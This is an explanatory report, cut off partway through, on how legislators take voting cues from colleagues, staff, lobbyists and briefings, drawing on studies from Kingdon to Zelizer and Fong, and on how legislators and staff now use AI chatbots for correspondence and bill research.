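# AI assistants in legislatures: effects on deliberation and on how members decide to vote

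## Where legislators get information and whose lead they follow

Legislators vote on far more proposals than they can study. They rely on staff, colleagues, lobbyists, party leaders and research offices to tell them what a bill does and whether to support it, and many now ask AI chatbots the same questions. The chatbots' effect on debate and votes depends a good deal on what they replace or add to. No known study has measured their effect on legislators' actual votes, but political scientists have studied the human sources for more than fifty years, mostly in the United States.

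Legislators are severely short of time even in a well-funded chamber. *Cue-Taking in Congress* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig, 2019) reports that the US Congress received over 12,000 bills in 2011–12. The House of Representatives' professional staff shrank from 11,537 in 1985 to 7,703 in 2015, and in some legislatures members have no personal staff. A model daily schedule that the Democratic campaign committee showed new members in 2013 had four hours for fundraising calls and none for reading other members' bills. *Examining Legislative Cue-Taking in the US Senate* (Box-Steffensmeier, Ryan and Sokhey, 2015) quotes Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader of the Senate, on being called away from fundraising with fifteen minutes to vote: "You don't have a clue what's on the floor." He said he listened to whispering staff, checked with the party leader, and then checked again on a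 sheet of paper at the clerk's table.

Daschle was looking for a cue, a signal such as a colleague's stated position that helps a legislator decide how to vote. Following such a signal instead of studying the bill is called cue-taking. The cue-giver is the person or group whose position others follow, often a committee member who knows the subject. Many studies look at cosponsorship, publicly adding one's name to a bill, because members do it long before any vote and often with little other information. Deliberation is discussion in which members give reasons, answer one another and may change their positions. A chamber can handle a lot of business through cue-taking with very little deliberation, though a good cue often reflects other people's deliberation in committee.

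An AI assistant is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce plausible continuations and then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A member types a question or pastes in a bill and usually gets a reply in ordinary prose within seconds. Some assistants first search the web or a store of documents. The assistant may be a public product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, or one that the legislature or a party supplies. It can summarise a bill, list the objections to it or recommend a vote, so it partly substitutes for both a research office and a trusted colleague.

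### Two studies of the House in 1969

The classic study of how members make up their minds is John Kingdon's *Congressmen's Voting Decisions* (1973). Kingdon asked members of the House about specific votes, at the time of the vote or within a few days, according to the archived record of the interviews, *Congressmen's Voting Decisions, 1969* (Kingdon 2014). He grouped members by party (with southern and northern Democrats separate) and length of service, drew a random sample from each group, and interviewed the same members several times during the session. Each interview reconstructed the steps, considerations and people that mattered in a decision. The unit of analysis was the decision, so one member could supply several. This is a better design than a general questionnaire because it is harder to answer a question about a specific recent vote with a statement of principle.

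Haston (1974), reviewing *Congressmen's Voting Decisions*, lists the seven kinds of influence that Kingdon compared across fifteen issues:

- constituents
- fellow members of Congress
- party leaders and ranking committee members
- interest groups
- the president's administration and the executive branch
- congressional staff
- the media and other reading

*Voting Decisions in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Giltinan, 2010), an honours thesis that applies Kingdon's framework to health care votes, found that constituents and fellow members had the most influence. Interest groups had limited influence unless they came from the member's own district. Leaders, the executive, staff and the media also ranked low, though they mattered more to members of the majority party, particularly when the president belonged to it too. Haston found the low rank of party and committee leaders surprising,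 and accepted it only on the assumption that members had answered truthfully. The low rank of staff also deserves some suspicion, because a member who reads a staff memo may credit its argument to the constituents it mentions and forget that staff chose to mention them.

Kingdon also described what members do when there is little disagreement. As Fong restates the rule in *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress*, a member who sees a broad consensus in the legislature, or in their own party, can join it, assuming that a vote which suits most colleagues will suit them too. The rule takes little effort to follow and is mostly sensible, but it works best when the others reached their positions somewhat independently. If most of them are following the same few people, a large majority contains less information than its size suggests.

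When a vote splits the chamber, members have no consensus to follow. The standard account of how they decide comes from Donald Matthews and James Stimson, whose 1975 book is described at length in *Good Intentions*, a law review article on committee reports. They hypothesized that a member facing a complex vote on an unfamiliar subject looks for a trusted colleague who knows more about the bill and with whom the member would probably agree after studying it. In this account, shared outlook matters as much as knowledge. Fong gives the example of a pro-business conservative, who learns little about an energy bill from the vote of an environmentalist liberal, however expert, because the two want different things from it.

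Matthews and Stimson asked a random sample of 100 House members 24 questions during the 1969 session, which Kingdon also studied. They concluded that nearly all members took cues most of the time, and more readily on bills that were complex, new or outside the usual ideological disputes. First a subcommittee took a position, which the full committee drew on. Influential members then took cues from committee members they sympathised with, which gave undecided members a choice of people to follow. Members of the majority party said they looked to the committee chair, and members of the minority to the ranking member, their party's senior person on the committee.

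The two researchers then wrote a computer program that predicted each member's vote from the positions of likely cue-givers, and tested it on the recorded votes of 1965 to 1969. It made about 400,000 predictions and got roughly 88% right. This is weaker evidence for cue-taking than it sounds, because many motions pass or fail by lopsided margins, which makes votes easy to predict, and a member who votes with the committee chair might have done so anyway. LSE's *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (2019) notes that legislators who share cues tend to be alike in the first place. Later researchers got around this problem by randomising who received a briefing, or by following members who joined a committee in mid-session. Using the second method, Fong estimates that cue-taking accounts for between 5.4% and 31.5% of voting decisions.

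There is also an awkward disagreement between the two 1969 studies. Kingdon ranked committee leaders low, while Matthews and Stimson found that members relied on them heavily. Part of the gap may come from the categories, since an ordinary committee member probably counted as a "fellow congressman" in Kingdon's list. Part may come from the votes. Kingdon's fifteen issues included civil rights and foreign policy, on which most members already had views, and Matthews and Stimson were interested in the bills nobody had read. The 2015 Senate study supports some such division of labour. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues used television footage of 16 votes to time when each senator voted, and treated early voters as likely cue-givers. Committee leaders and senior senators generally voted early. Party leaders did so only on contentious votes. One aide recalled Republican senators arriving for agriculture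 votes and asking "How did Conrad vote?", because Conrad Burns was the colleague who knew the subject. (Voting early does not prove that anyone followed, of course. Experts may simply have less to think about.)

### Values, lobbyists and endorsements

State legislators give different answers from those in Washington. *Voting Cues in Two State Legislatures* (1985) applied Kingdon's model in interviews with 141 legislators in Oklahoma and 147 in Kansas. In both states, legislators most often named their personal values, which are not among the seven outside influences in Haston's list. The other influences they named also differed from those an earlier researcher had reported for northeastern states.

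Voting records are consistent with legislators' claims in interviews that they follow their own values, which might otherwise be dismissed as self-flattery because few politicians will tell an interviewer that they vote as they are told. Matsusaka (2024) found that when a legislator's ideology conflicted with citizens' preferences, the legislator followed ideology 72% of the time. Competitive districts made no detectable difference, which is hard to reconcile with the importance of constituents in Kingdon's interviews.

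Legislators who vote on their values may still need cues. A legislator with firm views on water policy has to find out what a particular water bill would do, and Fong argues that members without expertise often cannot tell how close a bill is to their own ideal. A colleague, a lobbyist or an AI assistant can supply that information, and each could sway the member's vote without changing the member's values.

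Much of the work of getting information to members of Congress falls to staff. For *Who Has the Ear of Congress?*, Hagedorn (2018) surveyed current and former policy staff about their sources in December 2013 and January 2014 and received 530 responses. About 310 people answered questions about how often in the past year they had relied on various sources for the issue that took most of their time. Trade associations led, with 47% relying on them often or all the time, compared with 31% for lobbyists and 29% for constituents. A fifth never relied on constituents. Hagedorn had expected staff to rely more on lobbyists and trade associations when issues were more complex, but found no such pattern.

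Only 9% of the current staff who received the survey replied. Hagedorn asked them about their main issue, on which they were probably best informed, so their answers are weak evidence about the many bills they only glanced at. Hagedorn also asked about other staff, congressional research offices, academics and the press but left those answers out of the paper, so trade associations ranked first among three sources and may not have ranked first overall.

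Studies of state legislatures also rank information sources differently. Felix and Miller cite one in which Minnesota legislators rated legislative staff more helpful on policy options than colleagues, constituents or lobbyists, and a Wisconsin study of written information that ranked staff fifth.

The best evidence on when an outside group's opinion counts comes from mail. Members of the House send one another "Dear Colleague" letters asking for support, 112 of them per legislative day by 2009–10. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig collected nearly 94,000 of the electronic ones from 1999 to 2010, matched them to 6,633 bills, and recorded which interest groups the letters named as endorsers. They then scored each group by its connections to other groups. Two groups counted as connected if they had signed the same "friend of the court" brief, a written argument that outsiders submit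 to the Supreme Court. The score is called eigenvector centrality, and it satisfies

λxᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

where xᵢ is the score of group i, aᵢⱼ is 1 if groups i and j are connected and 0 if not, and λ is a scaling constant (the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections). A group scores high when its partners score high, so ties to a few central groups can be worth more than ties to many obscure ones.

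With a bill's other characteristics held constant, the model predicted 33 cosponsors if its endorsers had no connections. One endorsement from the Anti-Defamation League raised the prediction to 38, and one from Planned Parenthood, among the best-connected groups, raised it to 51. Without such a group, a sponsor would have needed 61 endorsements from groups with average or fewer connections to reach 51. The effect was limited to the early stage. Once a bill had reached committee or the floor, the connections of its best-connected endorser no longer predicted success, though the numbers of endorsing groups and cosponsors did predict passage. By then members have fewer bills to consider and have heard from more people, and they cannot withdraw a vote as they can a cosponsorship. Giltinan's much smaller study of health care votes also placed interest groups' influence early, during drafting.

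None of this was an experiment, and a bill with broad appeal may attract both a prominent endorser and many cosponsors even if neither influences the other. The measure of connection also doesn't capture influence in general, since the US Chamber of Commerce, which Hagedorn lists as the top spender on federal lobbying in 2017, scores barely above the minimum that the study assigned to groups with no connections. The timing is still useful because it suggests that a quick outside signal has the most effect when a member knows least.

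### What each source knows, wants and risks

Members rarely get disinterested advice, but the advice they get often comes from someone whose interest they can guess at and whom they will meet again.

| Source | What they know | What they want | Can the member see that interest? | What they stand to lose by misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague on the committee | The bill, and how groups and voters are likely to react | Success for their side of the bill, and standing in the chamber | Mostly: party, district and voting record are public | Trust, and support for their own bills |
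| Staff member | The member's record and district; the subject, often at second hand | The member's success, and a career | Mostly, but not always who briefed them | The job |
| Lobbyist | One subject in depth | The client's preferred outcome | Usually, though not always who drafted the bill | Access to the office |
| Party whip | How party colleagues intend to vote | Enough votes for the party's position | Yes, it is the job | Goodwill at the next close vote |
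| Research service | Law, budgets and evidence | A name for neutrality with every party | There should be little to see | Credibility, and in time funding |

The penalties in the last column are inferred from each person's position, not measured. The other columns have some evidence behind them, though not all of it is reassuring. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig point out that a bill's sponsor knows the text but has no incentive to warn a colleague of political trouble in it. They add that the reader of a Dear Colleague letter cannot tell whether an endorsement came from a group the sponsor approached or from one that wrote the bill. Lobbyists have reason to be reliable because they will need the same office again, but members were hearing agreeable advice long before chatbots. Hagedorn also cites research showing that committees invite experts who already share the chair's views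 and that groups tend to lobby their allies.

Legislators get information from party whips and from nonpartisan research staff. Evans reports in *Growing the Vote* that early whips in the US House counted their party colleagues' preferences before major votes and made sure that supporters turned up. A whip's information is therefore mostly about other members, and is not regarded as neutral analysis. State legislators began creating fiscal offices in the mid-twentieth century to get a view of the budget independent of the governor's, and Short reports in *An Examination of the Effects of Institutional and Individual Characteristics* that every US state legislature now has such staff. Congress, however, has been spending less on neutral advice. Its three main nonpartisan support agencies lost 37% of their staff, and it abolished a fourth, the Office of Technology Assessment.

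An AI assistant fits none of the rows in the table. It can answer questions on nearly every subject at any hour, which no colleague can. But it has no seat, job or access to lose if it misleads a member, and the member usually cannot see what instructions or commercial interests shaped the answer. Its supplier has a reputation to protect, but a company with millions of customers is only mildly deterred by the risk of displeasing one legislator.

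Most of this evidence comes from the US Congress, where members can and do vote against their party. In the 1960s, Miller and Stokes remarked in *Constituency Influence in Congress* on how irregular party voting was in the House compared with the British House of Commons. Under strict party discipline, which is common in parliamentary systems, the party settles most final votes in advance, leaving little for a cue from a colleague or a chatbot to influence. But some members still have to work out the party's line beforehand, propose amendments and question witnesses in committee, and they are as short of time as anyone else. If the rest of the party then votes as instructed, a mistaken briefing that reaches its spokesperson before the party meeting could affect more votes than it would in Washington.

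## Field evidence on briefings, colleagues' cues and group discussion

Legislators tend to choose friends who are like them, a tendency called homophily, so two members who share an office might have voted alike even if they had never met. Voting records alone cannot separate homophily from influence, and neither can interviews. In the Niskanen Center's 2022 podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer pointed out that a member who consults a friend may only be checking that a decision already made isn't crazy.

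A stronger test is to change what one member knows, for reasons unrelated to that member's friend, and see what the friend does. Zelizer's study of randomised briefings and Fong's study of mid-session committee appointments both use this approach. The results support much of what members told interviewers in 1969, but some of the estimates are less certain than the headline figures suggest.

### Briefings on randomly chosen bills

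*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports an experiment in an unnamed Southern state legislature. In 2015 Zelizer was a doctoral student and an unpaid intern for its Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan, voluntary group of members interested in veterans' issues, with no formal power over bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills, nearly all the veterans' bills of the session, and approached 76 of the 99 members of the lower house. For each member, he chose four of the bills at random to brief them on. This gave 1,216 pairs of a member and a bill, 304 with a briefing and 912 without.

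His dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018), describes the meetings. All 76 members agreed to meet, and he briefed 74 in person. Each got a short printed report on every assigned bill, covering its sponsors, the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. One bill concerned a state scholarship that stopped after a fixed number of course credits. Students training as military officers had to take extra courses, so their scholarships could run out up to two semesters early. The bill would have exempted those courses, at a cost of at least $200,000 a year. Zelizer told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he left out what other politicians and interest groups thought of them.

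Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which they had a briefing and 8.1% of those on which they had none. Adjusting for differences between bills and between members reduced the gap to 5.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7. Zelizer reports this as a 60% increase, which amounts to about one extra cosponsorship for every 20 briefings he gave.

Zelizer found similar effects for bills that reached the floor, where everyone would hear of them anyway, and bills that died in committee (5.8 and 5.2 points). Reminding members that the bills existed is therefore unlikely to explain the effects on its own.

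One briefing had the opposite effect. The bill contained a drafting error serious enough to draw in powerful lobbyists, and Zelizer's briefing was critical of the bill. The sponsor later corrected the error and appealed for cosponsors during the floor debate. Among members who were not briefed, 78% cosponsored the bill and 93% voted for it. Briefed members were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it, even though the error had been fixed by then. A briefing can apparently still affect a vote after it is out of date. But Zelizer singled out this bill after seeing what had happened to it, and the comparison involves only 76 people. It is also the experiment's only evidence about contested votes, because no other bill received any votes against it.

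The same bill affects the 60% figure because it collected about half of all the cosponsorships in the experiment. A rough calculation from Zelizer's counts suggests that briefings raised the cosponsorship rate on the other 15 bills from about 4% to 10%. Excluding that bill hardly changes the effect in percentage points but more than doubles the percentage increase.

Most of the members who responded to the briefings were already inclined to agree with the sponsor. Zelizer measured this by the share of the sponsor's other bills that each member had cosponsored. Briefings made little difference among members with a low share, but doubled cosponsorship, from 5.1% to 10.7%, among those near the average. He concludes that neutral information widened the gap between likely supporters and everyone else. This is plausible, but when he measured agreement using cosponsorships from the previous session,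 which the briefings cannot have affected, the pattern was weaker and could have been due to chance.

The setting probably helped too, because the legislators Zelizer briefed had hardly anyone else to ask about veterans' issues. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs some years earlier. After that, the median House member's cosponsorship of veterans' bills fell from 12.5% to 4.7%.

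### From one officemate to another

Most members of this legislature shared a suite with one or two colleagues. Their aides sat together in a common room in front of the members' private offices. Zelizer had a small desk in one of these common rooms and told the Niskanen Center he soon noticed that the office's daily activity took place there. If members passed on what he had told them, they would probably tell a colleague in the same suite.

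Members chose their suitemates, always from their own party in this study, but the briefings were assigned at random. For any bill, chance therefore decided whether a member's suitemate had been briefed on it. If members cosponsored more often when only the suitemate had been briefed, the suitemate must have influenced them, whether through a long conversation, a quick word in the corridor or the sight of the suitemate's name on the bill.

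Zelizer ran the experiment again in 2016 with 16 new bills and 81 members. This time he never briefed two members of a suite on the same bill, which gave him more cases in which only the suitemate had the information. *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) combines the two years. Excluding members with an office to themselves, there were 2,080 pairs of a member and a bill, in four groups: neither suitemate briefed, only the member, only the suitemate, or both.

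In the dissertation's version of the analysis, a briefing raised a member's own rate of cosponsorship by 4.5 percentage points and an officemate's by 3.5, from a base of about 10%. The indirect effect was thus about 80% as large as the direct one, which is the study's best-known finding. When both officemates had a briefing, cosponsorship rose by 11.8 points, more than the two separate effects added together. Members seem to have been more easily persuaded when they heard about a bill twice.

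The indirect effect also came later. Zelizer gave his briefings between weeks five and eight of a session of about fourteen weeks. Support began to rise around week eight or nine among the briefed members, and around week ten or even twelve among their suitemates. Nearly all the indirect effect was on bills that reached the floor (8.6 points, compared with 0.3 for bills that failed in committee). Both patterns fit Kingdon's account, in which members don't ask for advice until they have to take a position.

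Zelizer (2018) reports the two years separately in *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"*, and they look quite different, which is a reason for caution.

| Data | Effect of own briefing | Effect of suitemate's briefing | Effect of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both years, adjusted for bill and member | 4.5 (1.9) | 3.5 (1.6) | 11.8 (2.9) |
| 2015 only, not adjusted for member | 4.3 (2.2) | 0.0 (1.9) | 10.5 (2.9) |
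| 2016 only, unadjusted | 16.7 (4.8) | 18.0 (4.4) | excluded by design |
| 2016 only, adjusted for bill and member | 4.4 (3.7) | 6.4 (3.0) | excluded by design |

*Percentage points of cosponsorship, with standard errors in brackets. The top row comes from Zelizer's dissertation and the others from the appendix.*

The 2016 estimates shrink by about two-thirds or more once Zelizer adjusts for which bills and members were involved. He attributes this to random assignment, which by chance put too many bills that would have attracted many cosponsors anyway in the group he briefed on. The adjustment is appropriate, and the combined estimates already include it, so the imbalance did not inflate the 80% figure. But the adjusted effect of a briefing in 2016 is barely larger than its standard error, so that year alone does not confirm the 2015 result.

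The larger problem is that the evidence for the cue comes almost entirely from 2016, the year with the unlucky draw. In 2015, a suitemate's briefing alone had no measurable effect. The 80% is therefore a ratio of two small, noisy numbers. With a standard error of 1.6, the effect on suitemates could plausibly be anywhere from about half a point to more than six. Zelizer put the ratio at about 60% in the 2022 interview. The finding that two briefings work better than one is based on 88 pairs, all from 2015.

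An advocate for a veterans' group gave some of the 2016 briefings. After adjustment, the advocate's briefings raised support by 0.7 points among the members who received them (standard error 3.6) and by 4.4 points among their suitemates (standard error 3.0). If the briefed members hardly moved, it is hard to see what their suitemates were following. The most likely explanation is noise, and the staff results are subject to the same noise.

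It is reasonable to conclude that officemates influenced each other on these bills. Nobody should rely on the 80%.

### Neighbours, and a corrected result

Rogowski and Sinclair (2012), however, in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Social Interaction with Endogenous Networks*, found no evidence over eight Congresses that US House members with nearby offices came to vote alike or cosponsor the same bills. They used the lottery that sets the order in which new members choose their offices, so luck partly determines who works near whom. In a separate analysis of the first 150 votes, reported in their supplementary appendix, the coefficient for having offices on the same floor was 0.03 (standard error 0.04), compared with 0.61 for belonging to the same party.

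This contradicts the suite experiments less directly than it may seem, because the lottery put strangers on the same corridor by chance, while Zelizer studied people who had chosen each other's company. Zelizer argues that members look for cues in networks they form themselves. A member may well ignore the colleague next door and phone a friend in another building. If so, trust matters more than distance, as Matthews and Stimson supposed.

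In *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special session. They then sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. The legislators who received them were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion. The study is useful because it covers a different state and measures actual votes, though it tested information about voters' opinions and not about what the bill would do.

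Alexander Coppock reanalysed the experiment in 2014 and concluded that the information had also spread between ideologically similar members, making its total effect nearly twice the original estimate. That result came from a coding error that recorded all members as equally similar. In a correction, *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2017) gives a best estimate of the indirect effect as a 15-point fall in support for the bill, with a 95% interval from a fall of 32.5 points to a rise of 20. He concludes that the experiment was too small to detect influence between members, so the wide interval is not evidence that there was none.

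### New committee members in Congress

Fong's study covers votes in both chambers of Congress over 36 years. Fong reasons that a member who joins a committee soon knows more about its subject than most colleagues do. If the member's friends take cues from them, those friends should start voting with the member more often on that committee's bills.

In 1976 Richard Born tested a similar idea and found no change in how often a state's delegation voted together after one of its members joined or left a committee. Fong sees two weaknesses in that test. Most committee assignments follow an election, when the balance of power and the agenda also change, and a fully informed delegation might not vote as a bloc.

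Fong therefore used only appointments made in mid-session, after a member had died, resigned or moved to another committee. There were 289 of these between 1979 and 2015. The next step was to identify each new committee member's likely followers: colleagues of the same party who had cosponsored at least ten of the member's bills in the previous three Congresses, or five if they belonged to the other party. (A Congress lasts two years.) Finally, Fong matched each pair of members to a similar pair in which nobody had joined the committee, and compared how agreement changed in the two. This method is called difference in differences. The equation is

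y(i,j,c,t+1) − y(i,j,c,t−1) = γ·e(i,c,t) + θ·x(i,j,t) + δ·e(i,c,t)·x(i,j,t) + β·z(i,j,c,t) + ε(i,j,c,t)

Here i is the possible cue-giver, j the possible follower, c the committee and t the Congress in which the appointment happened. The left side is the change in how often i and j voted the same way on the committee's bills, from the Congress before the appointment to the one after it. On the right, e is 1 if i joined the committee and 0 if not, and x is 1 if j had often cosponsored i's bills. The term z stands for party and other characteristics of the pair, and ε for everything the model leaves out. The coefficient δ measures cue-taking, which is the extra rise in agreement when i gains expertise and j tends to listen to i.

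Fong estimates δ at 2.9 percentage points. Connected pairs had agreed on 73.5% of votes before the appointment, so the new expertise removed about a ninth of their disagreement, or disagreement on 3.9 votes per Congress. When Fong repeated the analysis as if the appointments had happened two Congresses earlier, the effect was small and statistically insignificant, as it should be if the method works.

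Several other checks rule out rival explanations. The effect was not strongest among followers who depended on the cue-giver to cosponsor their own bills, as it should have been if they were giving in to pressure. Friends of new committee members also moved closer to a longer-serving committee member who had voted like the newcomer all along, so the effect was not just newcomers changing their own votes. Friends also kept voting with members who had left a committee and lost their say over its agenda, which suggests that general knowledge of a subject is enough to keep a following.

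The estimate that cue-taking accounts for 18.4% of votes, with a range from 5.4% to 31.5%, assumes that each source of cues changes a different set of votes. The average member had 45.6 sources, counting a colleague once for each committee seat. Fong multiplies this by 3.9 votes per source to get about 176 changed votes out of some 945 per Congress. If three trusted colleagues on the same committee give the same advice about the same bill, the calculation may count one changed vote three times. The published range reflects statistical uncertainty but not this possible double counting. Fong notes that the estimate could also be too low, because new committee members know less than they will later and their cues may grow stronger. The 2.9 points are well supported, but the 18.4% is only a rough indication that cue-taking is common.

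The effect of cues was 4.5 points for pairs from opposite parties and 1.4 points, which could be chance, for pairs from the same party. Fong's explanation is that a party colleague's advice usually matches what the party is doing anyway, so it rarely changes a vote, whereas a trusted opponent can tell a member something new. Members of the same party also had less room to converge, since they already agreed 84% of the time, compared with 55% for members of opposite parties. The effect did not weaken as Congress polarised after 1994, but cross-party connections have become less common since 2010.

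### What discussion changed

Zelizer's *Talking Shops* (2022) tested the effects of group discussion of bills in two experiments, run in successive years with a state legislature's bipartisan caucus of first-term members. Members named several bills they were willing to present, and the one they presented was chosen at random.

His dissertation describes the procedure for 45 bills put forward by 16 members. Sponsors did not learn which of their bills had been chosen until the meeting had begun, so none could have stayed away out of dislike for the choice. Seven of the 16 never came, leaving 25 bills from nine sponsors. The presentations mixed technical detail with personal appeals. One sponsor explained which highways would be open to buses driving on the shoulder and cited another state's safety record. Another, who wanted emergency crews to carry a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, said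 his brother-in-law had died of one. Members asked what the bills would cost and whether existing law already covered the problem.

*Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change*, PoliSciData's summary of the published article, reports that bills chosen for discussion got about twice as much support from caucus members as the others. The effects were similar in size within and across parties. Among the 25 bills analysed in the dissertation, discussion had raised cosponsorship by 4.4 points among members of the other party and not at all within the sponsor's own, which nearly closed the gap between the parties. The article's fuller data still suggest that members can persuade colleagues in the other party, but no longer that discussion has a larger effect on them than on members of the sponsor's party.

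In *Talking*, Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs (2023) independently reran the analysis with Zelizer's data and reproduced the main results. Discussion raised cosponsorship by 4.9 points among members who attended the meetings, and by 5.9 points among attendees from the other party. Across all legislators the effect was 2.0 points, not distinguishable from zero. Of the nine groups in the original table, only the two attendee groups showed a statistically significant effect.

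Some of the replication's tests look stronger than this, with significant effects in eight of nine groups, but they treat every legislator's decision on a bill as a separate piece of evidence. Whole bills were randomly assigned to be discussed, so the number of bills matters more than the number of decisions. When Lee-Whiting and colleagues allowed for this, the effects remained significant in three groups, and one of those three has the same standard error as in the simpler analysis, which looks like a copying error. They did not try to replicate the results on votes. In the dissertation, those results rest on only eight bills, and the estimated effect on the other party rises from 10 points to 35 when Zelizer adjusts for ideology.

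Discussion had no detectable effect on whether bills passed or how members amended them, but the experiments were too small to provide much evidence on either. In the dissertation, discussion lowered the passage rate by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 18, so the true effect could be large in either direction.

It is also unclear how much of the extra support came from better understanding. Zelizer's qualitative evidence, as PoliSciData summarises it, points to reputation and reciprocity. New members who listen to a colleague's pitch may sign the bill partly because they will soon be pitching their own. This is a normal part of building a coalition, but it differs from being persuaded by a good argument.

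A friendly discussion can miss an important objection, as happened with one bill outside the experiment. A first-term Democrat presented a proposal to the caucus to require booster seats for children up to the age of twelve, and a Republican member signed on. Nobody at the meeting raised the objection that mattered most to the Republicans' own voters, which was that the bill was government interference in parenting. It passed both chambers, with most House Republicans in favour. Tea Party activists then attacked it on those grounds, and the legislature recalled it from the governor's desk and killed it. The Republican withdrew his name. According to Zelizer, Republicans also withdrew their support for the Democrat's other bills and obstructed his attempts to pass uncontroversial ones.

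### What an assistant could alter

All of Zelizer's experiments took place in one part-time legislature with few staff. The briefings dealt only with veterans' bills, which almost nobody wants to be seen opposing, and he measured support mainly by cosponsorship, which is easy for a member to do. Zelizer expects much less influence between officemates on contested or prominent issues, where members already know more. Fong's work shows that cues matter for real votes in Congress, but it cannot show what the cue-givers said. None of these researchers studied AI assistants, so applying their results to assistants requires inference.

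In Zelizer's experiments, a briefing raised cosponsorship by about five points. An assistant could change both the size of that effect and how often members are briefed. Zelizer needed about three weeks to cover some 300 pairs of a member and a bill, which an assistant could do in an afternoon. It is unknown whether members would give an assistant's summaries as much weight as they gave briefings from someone who worked for a caucus they knew and whom they could question in person.

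The second quantity is how much one member's position influences another's. Members who can ask an assistant may consult knowledgeable colleagues less, which would weaken the cues that Fong measured. Or they may repeat the assistant's answer to a suitemate, who would take it as a friend's judgment. An error in one member's briefing could then affect people who never used the assistant.

An assistant could also increase or reduce how much members learn from discussion. Someone who had asked an assistant for the strongest objections to the booster-seat bill might have brought up the activists in time. But the measurable gains in Zelizer's caucus were among members who came to the meetings, and a member who already has a summary of the bill has less reason to attend.

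## How legislators use AI assistants now, and under what rules

Legislators and their staff use AI assistants every day, mostly for letters, press releases, speeches and background research. Some also ask for a summary of a bill shortly before they vote on it. Nearly all the evidence comes from surveys and press interviews, so it depends on what people are willing to admit. Legislatures' rules deal mainly with confidential data and careless drafting, and barely cover the advice that assistants give.

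### How many use them

The most often quoted figures for the American states come from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a nonpartisan body that serves legislators and their staff. In 2024, NCSL heard from staff in at least eight states who were using AI tools, and in at least 20 who were considering them. In its later survey, 44% of state legislative staff used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20% the year before (The Economist, *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking*, 2026). Pluribus News published both percentages in August 2025, so they are already old for this subject.

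The survey's figures were probably too low even then. McNally, in *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter for state legislatures, quotes NCSL's Will Clark describing the respondents as "people taking surveys willing to admit that they're using this." A survey about AI may also attract people who like AI, which would raise the figures. A bigger limitation is that NCSL surveyed staff. Legislators without their own staff use AI assistants themselves, so the survey could easily miss the people who depend on them most.

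The closest measure of Washington's reliance on AI is a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by Penta Group, a consultancy. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27% of them said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which put AI level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used it at least once a day. Daily use was more common among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%), and 13% of Democrats avoided AI entirely, compared with 5% of Republicans.

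The sample behind these numbers mixes Congress with the administration and federal agencies, whose officials do not vote on bills. Saying that AI "informs" a person's perspective could also mean either that they changed their mind about a policy or that they read one summary of it.

Many members of Congress apparently don't use AI assistants themselves, even as Congress writes rules for the technology (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026, *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*). But a member who never opens a chatbot can still receive work that staff produced with one. Representative Cleo Fields of Louisiana does not use AI at all, while his press secretary estimates that it saves her three or four hours a week. Their example appears in *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post investigation published in August 2026 that draws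 on internal House and Senate policies and interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. It is the fullest account so far of how any national legislature uses AI assistants.

In preliminary data from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, 88% of parliaments worldwide report using AI (cited in Rey, 2026, *From Shadow to Institutional AI*). The figure counts institutions, so it would presumably include a parliament that uses AI only to transcribe its debates. At a 2026 meeting in Rome, officials from 23 parliaments discussed "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff and members use without approval. According to a report of the meeting, this use is a sign that the official tools don't meet people's needs.

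### From the mailbag to the vote

Most of the chatbot uses that legislators and staff describe are much closer to finding a reporter's phone number, which has no plausible effect on legislation, than to explaining a bill to a member ten minutes before the vote, which might have one.

Mail and press work is the most common use of AI assistants and the least connected to voting. Fields's press secretary, Sydney Broome, asked Claude for the television stations, newspapers and reporters in a town she did not know well, then called them. A Republican aide gave Claude years of his text messages and had it build a database of every reporter he had dealt with. In Britain, the Labour MP Mike Reader, who gets more than 500 emails a week, defended using ChatGPT for casework after he was seen doing so on a train, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*.

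Some congressional offices have AI assistants sort constituents' mail. This could affect how members vote, since constituents ranked among the strongest influences on a vote in Kingdon's interviews. If an assistant groups a thousand letters into five themes, the member will learn the district's opinion through those themes. Nobody has checked how well the sorting works in practice.

Some legislators also use AI assistants for research, which bears more directly on how they vote. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama talks to ChatGPT on long drives, asking about Medicare and Medicaid, the two large public health insurance programmes. He told the Post that it was like talking to an expert, but added, "You don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct." While working on a housing bill that later passed, Representative Mike Flood of Nebraska asked a chatbot where private equity firms were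 buying up family homes. Senator Elizabeth Warren uses AI to look up demographic information. In Kansas, Representative Nick Hoheisel pastes in bill language to find out which other states have the same provision. He told The Economist that research that used to take hours now takes minutes.

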